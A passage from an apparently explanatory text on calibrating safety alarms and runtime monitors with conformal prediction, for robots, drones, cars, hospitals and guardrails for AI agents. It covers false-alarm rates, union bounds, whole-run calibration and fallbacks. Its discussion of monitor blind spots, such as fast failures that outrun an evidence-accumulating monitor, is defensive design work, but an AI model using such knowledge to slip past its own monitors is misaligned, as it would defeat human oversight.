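The alarm is 0.05-safe in every row. When 1% of situations are unsafe (a base rate of 1%), about 11 out of 12 alarms are false, because safe situations, where false alarms occur, outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.96%.

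Accepting more misses can raise the share of alarms that are true. At a base rate of 1%, that share rises from 8% to 18.5% with the grasping alarm's other setting, which has 10% misses and 4% false alarms. In 10,000 situations, this setting misses 5 more dangers and gives 693 fewer false alarms. Whether it is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with an interruption.

Laboratory tests can make an alarm look more trustworthy than it will be in use, because researchers often collect many failures. Podolinsky and colleagues can calculate a minimum share of true alarms if they know the base rate of failure and have limits on both false alarms and missed failures. A limit on only one of these errors gives no useful minimum. If the alarm sounds in at most 20% of successful runs and catches at least 35% of failures, their minimum is 70.7%, but well over half of the calibration runs were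 failures. If a robot failed in only 5% of its runs, the same limits would guarantee a minimum of only 8.4%.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system makes a decision. Sandireddy's best false-alarm rate for a 5% target was 1.2%. At that rate, a fire camera that checks one image a minute would raise about 17 false alarms a day. The real number could be lower, because D-Fire contains many scenes that resemble fire.

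*Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports false alarms per hour for a system that uses sound to warn of hidden hazards on the road. With limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on the false alarm rate per short stretch of recording, the system raised 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of driving without hazards. These figures come from only about six minutes of such driving, so one more or one fewer alarm would change them by nearly ten per hour.

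### How people respond to false alarms

Designers of safety systems often set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss as little as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most of the resulting alarms are false, and people then often respond to alarms more slowly and less frequently. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

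*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites estimates that between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid. At a base rate of 1%, the grasping alarm's share of false alarms would be in this range. In one study in the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Another review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and in some hospitals staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

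Much of this evidence comes from staff reports of their own behaviour, so it does not show how many dangers they overlooked. Individual cases show how harm can happen. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff noticed the drop late. They resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal".

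Experiments with drivers have given more mixed results. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, tested 110 people in a driving simulator. Some received warnings that an ambulance or police car was approaching from behind, and some of these warnings were false. On the third occasion, drivers whose warnings had all been true took an average of 14.2 seconds to move over once the vehicle was visible, compared with 18.3 seconds for those who had received at least one false warning.

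However, one false warning had made no significant difference on the second occasion, when the averages were 17.9 and 17.1 seconds. Weibull and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which false alarms hardly changed drivers' behaviour as long as they were a minority. In one of those studies, young drivers reacted differently when more than 60% of warnings were false, but drivers over the age of 60 did not. If false alarms matter only when they are the majority, an alarm with the grasping system's error rates would be near that limit at a base rate of 10% and far beyond it at 1%.

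Imperfect warnings can still be better than none. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) mention simulator studies in which warnings sped up braking even though more than 20% of them were false. In their own first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the timing of the warning sound varied. Viewers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began when the sound came half a second early, compared with 289 milliseconds when the two began together.

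Warning earlier also means predicting further ahead. Song and Wolfe expect this to make warnings less reliable, and *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* adds that a danger then has more time to disappear on its own. Both effects make the scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap more, so if ε stays fixed, earlier warnings bring more false alarms.

A stricter limit on misses can therefore leave more dangerous situations without a response. Suppose nurses ignore 20% of the alarms from a system with a 5% miss rate, because most of its alarms are false. They fail to respond to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%, of dangerous situations. If allowing a 10% miss rate reduced false alarms enough that the nurses ignored only 5% of alarms, the total would fall to 14.5%.

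## From one decision to a whole run

The limits on misses and false alarms described so far apply to a single decision, such as whether to warn about the next three seconds of driving. But a car that checks its predictions ten times a second makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, and an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task.

False alarms add up over these decisions, as the hospital robot's hard bumps did over a day. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run of 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Neighbouring steps usually resemble one another, so false alarms tend to cluster and the real chance is often lower.

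How misses affect a whole run depends on whether one alarm is enough. If a drone lands at the first warning, the system misses an unsafe run only if it never raises an alarm, and every extra step is another chance to catch the danger. If each unsafe step does its own damage, the system has to catch every one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an AI assistant that can send emails and transfer money, with a guardrail that checks each action before it happens. Transfers are irreversible, so a single harmful one that gets through makes the whole run unsafe.

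If the guardrail misses each harmful action independently with probability m, a run of H harmful actions is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᴴ. For m = 5% and H = 20, this is 64%. Most actions in a real run are harmless, and if only a share q of the H actions are harmful, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qm)ᴴ. With q = 2%, the probability falls to about 2%. A designer who doesn't know q in advance can't rely on this lower figure.

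### The union bound

A simple inequality limits the risk for a run without requiring q or independence. Let N be the number of steps in a run at which a harmful action gets through. If there is at least one such step, N is at least 1, so the probability of this happening cannot exceed the average of N. That average is the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step H).

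By the union bound, the designer can keep the total chance of a miss over 20 steps within 5% by holding the miss rate at each step to 5%/20, or 0.25%. Under the earlier rule for the minimum number of unsafe cases, this takes at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 cases, instead of 19 for a single decision. Lindemann and colleagues needed 399 recordings for their car for the same reason.

Even the smaller number can be hard to reach. Ray had 23 language models judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, and calibrated each judge on half of the data. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit on a single action, so at that limit every judge had to block everything.

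The union bound also overstates the risk when failures overlap. If the guardrail fails at all 20 steps of the same unusual run, adding the 20 probabilities counts that run 20 times.

### Calibrating on the loss of a whole run

The designer doesn't need to divide by 20 if they treat each run as a single case. Suppose the guardrail blocks every action whose danger score is at or above a threshold. For each past unsafe run, the designer records the lowest danger score among its harmful actions. The guardrail blocks all the harmful actions in that run if and only if its threshold is no higher than the recorded score.

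Each run now has one score, however many steps it contains. If the new unsafe run is exchangeable with the past ones, the usual rank argument applies, and 19 past unsafe runs are enough for a 5% limit. Ray proves a version that calibrates on safe and unsafe runs together. It limits how often a harmful action gets through among all runs, rather than among unsafe runs only.

Calibrating on whole runs requires the runs to be exchangeable, so an engineer needs complete runs of the same kind of task, with every harmful action labelled. An engineer who calibrates on single actions can instead collect harmful ones from many sources, as long as they resemble those the assistant will propose.

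The same method limits false alarms when each safe run is scored by its highest danger score. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the union bound. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, 18 in this study, and it sometimes reproduces an image from its training data. The monitor is meant to detect such a copy before the image is finished. With a 5% limit on false alarms per image, the union bound needed at least 359 harmless runs for calibration, while whole-run calibration needed only 19. The researchers had 383, so they could try both methods, and they did so with two scores. One measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input, and the other measures how uneven its internal activity is.

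| Score | Calibration | False alarms | Copies caught | Average noise level at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to input | Each step | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
| Response to input | Whole run | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.4 |
| Uneven activity | Each step | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.9 |
| Uneven activity | Whole run | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.7 |

A higher noise level means an earlier decision. The union bound left more than half of the permitted false alarms unused, because the scores at neighbouring steps were strongly related. Whole-run calibration used nearly all of them and caught copies earlier, though for the first score the gain was tiny. Both methods caught almost every copy, but the test made this easy, because Jing and colleagues left out images that were neither clear copies nor clearly new.

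Even with whole-run calibration, a whole run is harder to cover than a single moment, because the largest error in a run is usually much larger than a typical one. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference for a simulated robot crossing a road among pedestrians. The monitor estimates from overhead images whether the way ahead has stayed clear for the last 17 time points, and subtracts a safety margin from the estimate. A 90% guarantee at one randomly chosen moment needed a margin of 0.56. A 90% guarantee at all moments of a run at once, calibrated on the largest error in each past run, needed a margin of 5.61. With the larger margin, the monitor could certify only 36.5% of moments as safe, down from 87.4%, although the way was clear practically all the time. A baseline that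 used the union bound over the 17 time points needed a margin of 6.68 even for the weaker, single-moment guarantee.

The runs used to set the threshold also have to be separate from those used to develop the score, as they are in Park and colleagues' robot monitor. *Dream2Discern* (2026), a system that predicts failures in teams of AI agents, uses the same training runs for both. The paper therefore describes its α as a nominal setting that does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

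### Learning from the moment a person says stop

Unsafe runs are often too scarce to divide into two sets. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman and colleagues prove that for one kind of score the designer can use every unsafe run twice. Their method also works when nobody can write down a formula for the safety score. A person watches the robot, usually in a simulator, and stops any run that starts to look unsafe. A run also ends when the robot reaches its goal or time runs out.

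The method keeps only the robot's state at the moment of stopping from each unsafe run. A drone's state can be nine numbers that give its position, orientation and velocity. The N stopping states form the calibration set. A new state's score is its distance to the nearest stopping state, and the alarm sounds if this distance is at most a cutoff r.

To find r, the designer measures the distance from each of the N stopping states to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances. The cutoff r is the k-th smallest distance, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

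Suppose a person stopped a drone in a corridor at 1, 2, 4 and 9 metres from the entrance. The distances from these points to their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2 and 5 metres. With ε = 0.4, k is 3, so the cutoff is 2 metres. The alarm therefore sounds within 2 metres of any of the four points, which covers the corridor from the entrance to 6 metres and from 7 to 11 metres. Four stopping states are too few for a strict limit such as 5%, which again requires at least 19.

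Using the same states to define both the score and the cutoff doesn't break the rule about separate data, because the method treats the new stopping state and the old ones alike. Feldman and colleagues start their proof by adding the new state to the N old ones and taking each state's distance to its nearest neighbour in this pool of N + 1. If the states are independent draws from one distribution, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank, so it is at most the k-th smallest of the other N distances with probability at least 1 − ε.

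Those N distances can differ from the ones the designer calculated beforehand, because the new state may be an old state's nearest neighbour. If the drone's next stopping point is at 3 metres, the distance for the old point at 4 metres shrinks from 2 metres to 1. Adding a point never increases a distance, so the cutoff calculated beforehand is at least as large as the one in the proof, and the alarm catches at least as many stopping states.

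This works with any measure of how different two states are. Feldman and colleagues mostly used the squared distance to the nearest stopping state minus the squared distance to the nearest state from a safe run. Including the safe runs makes the alarm sound less often where the robot has flown safely before, and the limit on misses stays the same.

### Why the limit carries over to the run

So far, the limit applies only to the state where the person would stop the run. During a flight, the alarm checks hundreds of states, which are not independent of one another. Feldman and colleagues handle this without the union bound or whole-run scores.

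Suppose a new run becomes unsafe. It ends at its first unsafe state, so its last state is a stopping state like those in the calibration set. If the alarm was silent during the whole run, it was also silent at that last state. The first event can't happen without the second, so its probability cannot be higher:

P(no alarm in the run | run becomes unsafe) ≤ P(no alarm at the last state | run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε.

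The proof does not use the length of the run. Alarms at earlier states can only lower the miss rate, but they can also occur in safe runs, and the theorem does not limit how often.

By a corollary, if β is the robot's base rate, the share of its runs that become unsafe, then at most a share εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. A designer who wants to keep that share within η can therefore choose ε = η/β. A robot that becomes unsafe in 52% of its runs needs ε = 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096, to keep unwarned failures to 5% of runs. If it failed in only 10% of runs, ε = 0.5 would be enough. In practice the designer has to estimate β from the demonstrations.

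### Drones in simulation and in a real room

Feldman and colleagues first simulated a drone that flew across a room with four obstacles its planning software did not account for. It crashed in 52% of demonstrations. They built an alarm from 25 unsafe runs with ε = 0.2 and tested it on 50 new flights, none of which ended in a collision. Under the corollary, up to 10.4% of runs could end in an unwarned crash. At that rate, the chance of 50 flights in a row without an unwarned crash would be only about 0.4%, so this alarm did better than its limit.

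The researchers then repeated the procedure 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe runs and a test set of 500 flights. The average share of unwarned crashes stayed within εβ at every ε they tried. As in the driving tests, this mainly confirms the mathematics. The score that used both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than the score that used only distance to unsafe states. A score that used only distance to safe states did badly, because many harmless flights started far from any recorded safe state. Among standard machine-learning classifiers given the same data, only one version of a random forest did about as well as the score that used both. The researchers had to hold back 10 of the 25 unsafe runs to calibrate these classifiers.

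A second simulated drone steered through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The alarm compared compressed versions of the images instead of positions and speeds. Over 20 random splits, each with 30 unsafe flights for calibration, the alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε for all types of compression. Simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

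For the hardware tests, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them because the drone flew too close over the table, through a ladder or too near the gate. Whenever the planned path entered the suspect region, the alarm, set with ε = 0.096, triggered a backup controller that steered towards recorded safe flights. The real drone then made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table than it had under the original controller in simulation, and it went around the ladder instead of through it. In a few flights it still entered states that the alarm rated as dangerous, perhaps because the real drone did not move exactly like the simulated one.

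These 30 flights show that the method can run on a real drone, but they hardly test the limit on misses. The researchers did not fly the original controller for comparison or report how many dangers the alarm missed. Even if all 30 flights had been safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%.

In simulation, the backup controller cut collisions from 52% to 14% in one set of 50 flights with ε = 0.1. That is above εβ, here 5.2%, which would apply to all collisions only if the fallback always worked. Over larger tests, the rate came close to εβ. The researchers also tried making the planner avoid the suspect region at all times, but the drone still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. Avoiding the region had changed the drone's behaviour, so the calibration set no longer described how it failed.

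### An alarm at the moment of impact

The proof relies only on the last state of the run, so an alarm that first sounds there counts as a success. A sensor on the drone's bumper that beeps on contact would detect every collision and never give a false alarm. It would satisfy the theorem for every ε, but it would beep too late to prevent a collision.

The simulated tests were less extreme than this, since the 50 flights without a collision show that the alarm sounded before contact. But a simulated flight can end as soon as the alarm sounds, while a real drone needs time and space to stop.

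Feldman and colleagues address this by labelling earlier states. The person can stop a run as soon as a collision seems imminent, or someone can review the recording afterwards and mark the state several steps before the failure. In the hardware tests, the researcher stopped flights early, and the suspect region extended outwards from the front of the obstacles.

If the designer calibrates the alarm on states a fixed number of steps before each crash, the theorem limits how often warnings come too late. Suppose a drone checks its state ten times a second and needs one second to stop. The designer uses the state ten steps before each crash as the calibration case. If the alarm has not sounded by that point in a new unsafe run, it was also silent at that state, and the theorem says this happens in at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs. The limit does not cover crashes in the first second, because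 those runs have no state ten steps before the crash.

Early labels are likely to cause more false alarms, as earlier warnings generally do. One second before a crash, the drone may have much the same position and speed as in a flight that turns away in time. A cautious person also changes what the limit refers to, because the alarm then predicts when that person would say stop, which may be long before any real danger.

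Podolinsky and colleagues address timing by having people mark the moment of failure in recordings of robots handling objects. They define it as the point where the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs help, and an alarm counts only if it comes by then. They also train their monitor only on the part of each failed run before that moment because, they argue, images of a cup already on the floor teach a monitor to recognise failures rather than predict them. At matched false-alarm rates, the trained monitor was up to 30% better at detecting failures early than the strongest learned alternative. However, their definition of early includes alarms raised in the same step as the failure.

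### Evidence that builds up during a run

Whole-run calibration and the stopping method both need a collection of past runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that limits false alarms over a whole run without needing past runs. "Anytime-valid" means the limit holds at every step, so an operator can check the monitor continuously and stop the run whenever it raises an alarm.

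The monitor checks a barrier certificate, a mathematical argument that an agent is safe. The certificate uses a function B that gives every state a danger value of zero or more. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of B at its start. An agent that starts at B = 0.03 is therefore 0.03-safe for that run. But engineers often train B on data, and it can become invalid if the agent's surroundings change.

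The monitor starts each run with an evidence value M = 1 and updates it at every step:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × change in B).

λ is the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets it before each step, based on the changes in B so far. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies M by 1.1, and a fall of the same size multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so neither does M, however the monitor sets λ. The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

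The limit follows from Ville's inequality. M is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, plays games that are fair or worse, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. The gambler's average holdings never exceed the initial dollar. If p is the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This holds for any number of games, even if they depend on each other, as long as each game is fair or worse given everything that came before.

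With the simplest bet, λ = 1/B, M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. A run that starts at B = 0.03 sets off the alarm when B reaches 0.6, but one that starts at 0.1 has to reach 2, which may be long after the robot has become unsafe. Cao and colleagues' adaptive bet depends on recent changes. It stops betting while B is falling, which preserves the evidence already gathered.

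They also let the alarm threshold vary over the run. A "patient" monitor requires more evidence early on, and an "impatient" one requires less. The table gives results for the adaptive bet on 400-step runs of a simple simulated system with a certificate they had proved valid. The last column is the highest false-alarm rate among 1,000 starting states.

| Monitor | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | Limit on false alarms per run | Highest observed rate |
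|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,092 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Impatient | 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |

Cao and colleagues prove an even lower limit for the patient monitor at each earlier step. Halfway through the run, for example, the chance that it has already raised a false alarm is at most about 0.7%.

They then tested two systems with invalid certificates. With the standard threshold, the adaptive monitor exceeded the 5% alarm rate for about 80% of starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the simple bet. In one system, a disturbance had invalidated the certificate, but no run became unsafe. The patient monitor still raised an alarm in 47% of runs. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but all of them would be false alarms in a warning system that predicts unsafe events.

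The reverse can also happen, because the method does not limit misses. Cao and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, with faults such as a rotated steering command or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs (46%). When the monitor's alarm triggered the brakes, this fell to 22% with the standard threshold, 36% with a threshold set to raise the alarm later, and about 11% (19 runs) with one set to raise it sooner. Raising the alarm sooner also increased the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, though no run without a fault set off the alarm.

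Most of the exits the monitor missed were fast. The arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. In a slower run, the alarm sounded at step 154, and without the brakes the arm would have left at step 206. A monitor that accumulates evidence over many steps is therefore better suited to gradual deterioration than to a sudden push.

The limit also applies only to one run, since M returns to 1 at the start of the next. To limit false alarms over many runs, Cao and colleagues suggest a union bound over the runs. For a robot that makes 40 runs a day, a daily limit of 5% leaves 0.125% for each run. This raises the standard threshold from 20 to 800, which gives the arm more time to leave the workspace before the alarm sounds.

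## What happens when warnings are acted on

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or a program responds to it, for example by braking, hovering or taking over the controls. How much safer the agent becomes depends on how well the response works and how many dangers the alarm misses.

### The risk that remains

Let r be the probability that the fallback averts the harm, given that the alarm has sounded in a situation that would otherwise become unsafe. Both the alarm and the fallback have to work, which happens with probability (1 − ε_w)r. With a base rate of β, the remaining risk is

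β[1 − (1 − ε_w)r].

For β = 0.1, ε_w = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.1 × (1 − 0.855), or 1.45%. On average, 100 out of 1,000 situations would become unsafe without a response. The alarm misses 5 of these and sounds in the other 95, where the fallback averts the harm in 85.5 cases and fails in 9.5. The misses and failures total 14.5.

Nearly two-thirds of the remaining harm comes from fallbacks that fail after a correct warning. Halving the miss rate to 2.5% would lower the risk to about 1.2%, while halving the fallback's failure rate (r = 0.95) would lower it to just under 1%. If the fallback always worked, the formula would reduce to βε_w, the limit in Feldman and colleagues' corollary.

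The value of r depends on the alarm. If a new version catches more dangers but only at the last moment, its miss rate falls, but r also falls because drivers have less time to brake. Distrust lowers r too. If nurses ignore 20% of alarms, r can be at most 80%, however good the treatment is.

### What a target requires of the alarm

To keep the combined system's risk within ε_a, we can solve the formula for the miss rate:

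ε_w ≤ 1 − (1 − ε_a/β)/r.

The table uses β = 0.1 and r = 0.9 again. The last column applies the earlier rule for the minimum number of past unsafe cases.

| Target ε_a | Highest permitted miss rate | Unsafe cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 2 |
| 2% | 11.1% | 8 |
| 1.45% | 5% | 19 |
| 1.1% | 1.1% | 89 |
| 1% | 0% | The alarm must always sound |
| 0.5% | None | No alarm is enough |

Even an alarm that misses nothing leaves a risk of β(1 − r), which is 1% here. To lower the risk to 0.5%, the designer has to improve the fallback until r is at least 95%, or make the agent safer. If the base rate β fell to 5%, a perfect alarm with the existing fallback would bring the risk to exactly 0.5%. All these figures are averages over calibration sets, like the miss rate they depend on.

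### When the fallback does harm

A fallback can also cause harm when nothing was wrong. A car that brakes suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind. Let f be the false-alarm rate and h the probability that a needless fallback makes a safe situation unsafe. The full risk is then

β[1 − (1 − ε_w)r] + (1 − β)fh.

With f = 10% and h = 2%, the extra term adds 0.18 percentage points to the 1.45%, which is little added risk when one situation in ten is dangerous. But if only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the risk without an alarm is 0.1%, and the same alarm and fallback raise it to about 0.21%. This car would be safer with the alarm switched off if fewer than about 0.23% of situations were dangerous.

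*CASEL* (2026), a method for AI agents that use software tools, makes a similar comparison for each action. It assigns each kind of intervention a residual-error ratio, 1 − r, which is the share of the risk that remains after the intervention. An intervention is worthwhile if the expected harm it removes exceeds its cost. For an action with an expected harm of 0.10, a fallback with r = 0.9 removes 0.09, so it is worthwhile if its cost is below 0.09. The paper's simulator uses one fixed ratio for each kind of intervention, although in practice the ratio depends on the tool and on whether the action is reversible.

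### Limiting harm without knowing the base rate

A designer who does not know β can limit the product βε_w directly. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate a phone's screen. It limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and let through. If blocking always averts the harm, this share is the remaining risk. The calibration set contains safe and harmful actions in their usual proportions, and the method chooses the loosest threshold for which

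(harmful actions let through + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration actions and α is the limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99 actions, but they don't all have to be harmful.

*CORA* describes a 1% limit as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. This is accurate only if the percentage is taken over all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system blocks 900, 10 harmful actions among the 100 carried out would satisfy the limit, even though they are 10% of what the agent does. *CASEL* instead limits the risk among the actions that the agent carries out directly.

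### A robot that may spill rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a complete system with an alarm and a fallback. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it must not spill more than five grains. A world model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a planned series of movements, learned from 650 recorded motions, half with an empty bottle. One version used only a wrist camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

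The robot's controller, trained to pour, proposes 16 movements at a time. The world model predicts their outcome, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill at each predicted moment. If the highest of these probabilities is below a cutoff, the robot makes the first eight movements and plans again. Otherwise the fallback takes over and holds the arm still.

To set the cutoff, the researchers let the robot spill rice 50 times without interference. For each spill, they recorded the highest predicted probability for the movements that caused it. With a 12% limit on misses, the cutoff is the sixth lowest of these 50 probabilities, which gives an average miss rate of 6/51, or 11.8%. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each version.

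| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for the predicted probability | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottle: trials with a spill | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: trials in which the robot could pour | 18% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 trials are consistent with the limit, because a true miss rate of exactly 12% would produce seven or more about 39% of the time. The touch sensor left the miss rate unchanged but greatly reduced false alarms. A camera cannot show whether an opaque bottle is full, so before calibration the camera-only version gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills. Its cutoff therefore had to be so low that the system also stopped most harmless pours.

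Acting on the alarm did not invalidate the calibration here, because the robot moves just as it did in the 50 calibration runs until the fallback takes over, and the trial ends at that point.

For the same reason, the experiment did not measure r. Every trial in which the fallback took over counted as a success, and nobody recorded whether rice still slid out of the tilted bottle. If holding still worked only 90% of the time, the spill rate with a full bottle would be 1 − 0.86 × 0.9, or about 23%.

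### Knowing when to step in but not how

The paper's other experiment shows how low r can be. The robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A safety filter learned when to take over and what to do next. The researchers tested three versions, 20 times each.

The version with only an ordinary camera took over before the wax overheated, on average, but it lifted the pan off the hotplate in only 3 of the 20 trials. Even a perfect alarm would be of little use with a fallback that fails this often. The version that also had an infrared camera, which could measure the heat, lifted the pan every time.

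The third version was trained with infrared images but used only the ordinary camera afterward. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its camera images showed no more about the temperature than before. It took over earlier than the infrared version and at less consistent temperatures. Training had taught it that lifting the pan cools the wax, which improved the fallback but not the information available to the alarm.

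### Keeping a way out

An engineer can also design the fallback so that it works whenever the alarm sounds in time. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) do this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* for robots that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. The network can fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as rain, so their planner always keeps a backup plan that does not need the network. The backup plan must end in a state where the robot can stay safe without the network, as a drone can after landing in a field.

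In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. It slowed down until it had found a plan for landing on the far side, then crossed. Another drone worked out its fallback only after its vision had failed, and had to crash-land on the road. The fallback itself caused the hazard, so a better alarm would not have removed it.

Sinha and colleagues adapt the conformal algorithm of Luo and colleagues to sound the alarm when the network's error exceeds a set size. They prove that if the alarm sounds by the time this happens, the robot stays safe for the rest of the run, provided that disturbances such as wind stay within known bounds. This makes r equal to 1. The probability that a run becomes unsafe is then at most

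δ + 1/(M + 1) + D,

where δ is the alarm's setting and M is the number of network failures in the calibration set. The base rate does not appear because the proof allows for a network that fails in every run.

The last term, D, accounts for feedback. The planner flies more cautiously than one without a fallback, and the alarm ends some runs early, so the network may fail in different situations from those in the calibration set. D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of situations, which also limits the effect of ordinary distribution shift. D is zero if the environment stays the same and the engineer collects the calibration data with the same planner and a supervisor that knows the robot's true position and triggers the fallback at the first failure. A simulator can easily provide such a supervisor, but a real robot would need an extra, more accurate sensor.

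Sinha and colleagues ran their main test on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. When the alarm went off, the aircraft braked to a stop. They calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. False alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit on misses. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would have left it if they had not braked. However, an aircraft cannot resume normal taxiing after the alarm, even if the rain stops.

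### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sinha and colleagues could say how many aircraft would have left the runway because a simulator can run the same situation again without braking. The definition in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* depends on what would have happened without the warning, which nobody can observe on a real road. So once drivers respond to the alarm, the cases needed to recalibrate it start to disappear from the records.

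Recalibrating a warning system on records collected while it was in use can set its threshold too high. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the predicted gap is 14 metres or less, and warned drivers always avoid the danger. The only unsafe cases left in the records are those the alarm missed, which all have predictions above 14 metres. If an engineer recalibrates on 19 of them, the new threshold is their highest prediction, perhaps 22 metres. The next records contain only unsafe cases with predictions above 22 metres, so each recalibration raises the threshold and adds false alarms.

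It is also a mistake to retrain the predictor on data that counts every averted danger as safe. The predictor then learns that a predicted gap of 6 metres usually ends safely, even though this happens only because drivers brake. An alarm based on the new predictions may fail to sound when braking is most necessary.

Doctors face the second problem with risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can lower the risk for women with high scores by prescribing aspirin. A new score fitted to the resulting outcomes would underestimate the danger to similar women who do not take aspirin.

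Repeatedly updating the score does not necessarily correct the error. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30%. That score leads to milder treatment, which leaves the patient with a 30% risk, so the score looks accurate even though the patient needed more treatment.

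### Leaving some people without a warning

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. They receive the usual care, and their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. Patients who were scored but not treated cannot replace this group, because their doctors knew the scores when they decided not to treat them.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes that a random holdout set works like a clinical trial and can also show whether the score helps. For an alarm, the engineer would silence it in the holdout group and record when it would have sounded. The engineer would then get the base rate and the miss rate from that group, and the remaining risk from the group that hears the warnings. Together, these rates determine r if needless fallbacks do no harm.

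The drawback is that people in the silent group lose the benefit of the alarm. Collecting enough data for a 5% limit means letting 19 situations become unsafe. With r = 0.9 and an existing alarm that misses 5%, warnings would have averted about 16 of them. If danger is rarer, the 19 cases take longer to collect, but the number that warnings would have averted stays the same. Few hospitals would accept 16 extra injuries, though a café might accept 16 extra coffee spills.

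Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, because it leaves everyone with an inaccurate score. Under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set grows no faster than N to the power 2/3, where N is the population size. With eight times as many patients, the cost per patient would be about half as large, so the argument is stronger for a national health service than for a single ward. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine the ethics of particular ways to choose holdout sets and make recommendations for researchers.

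### When people adapt to the threshold

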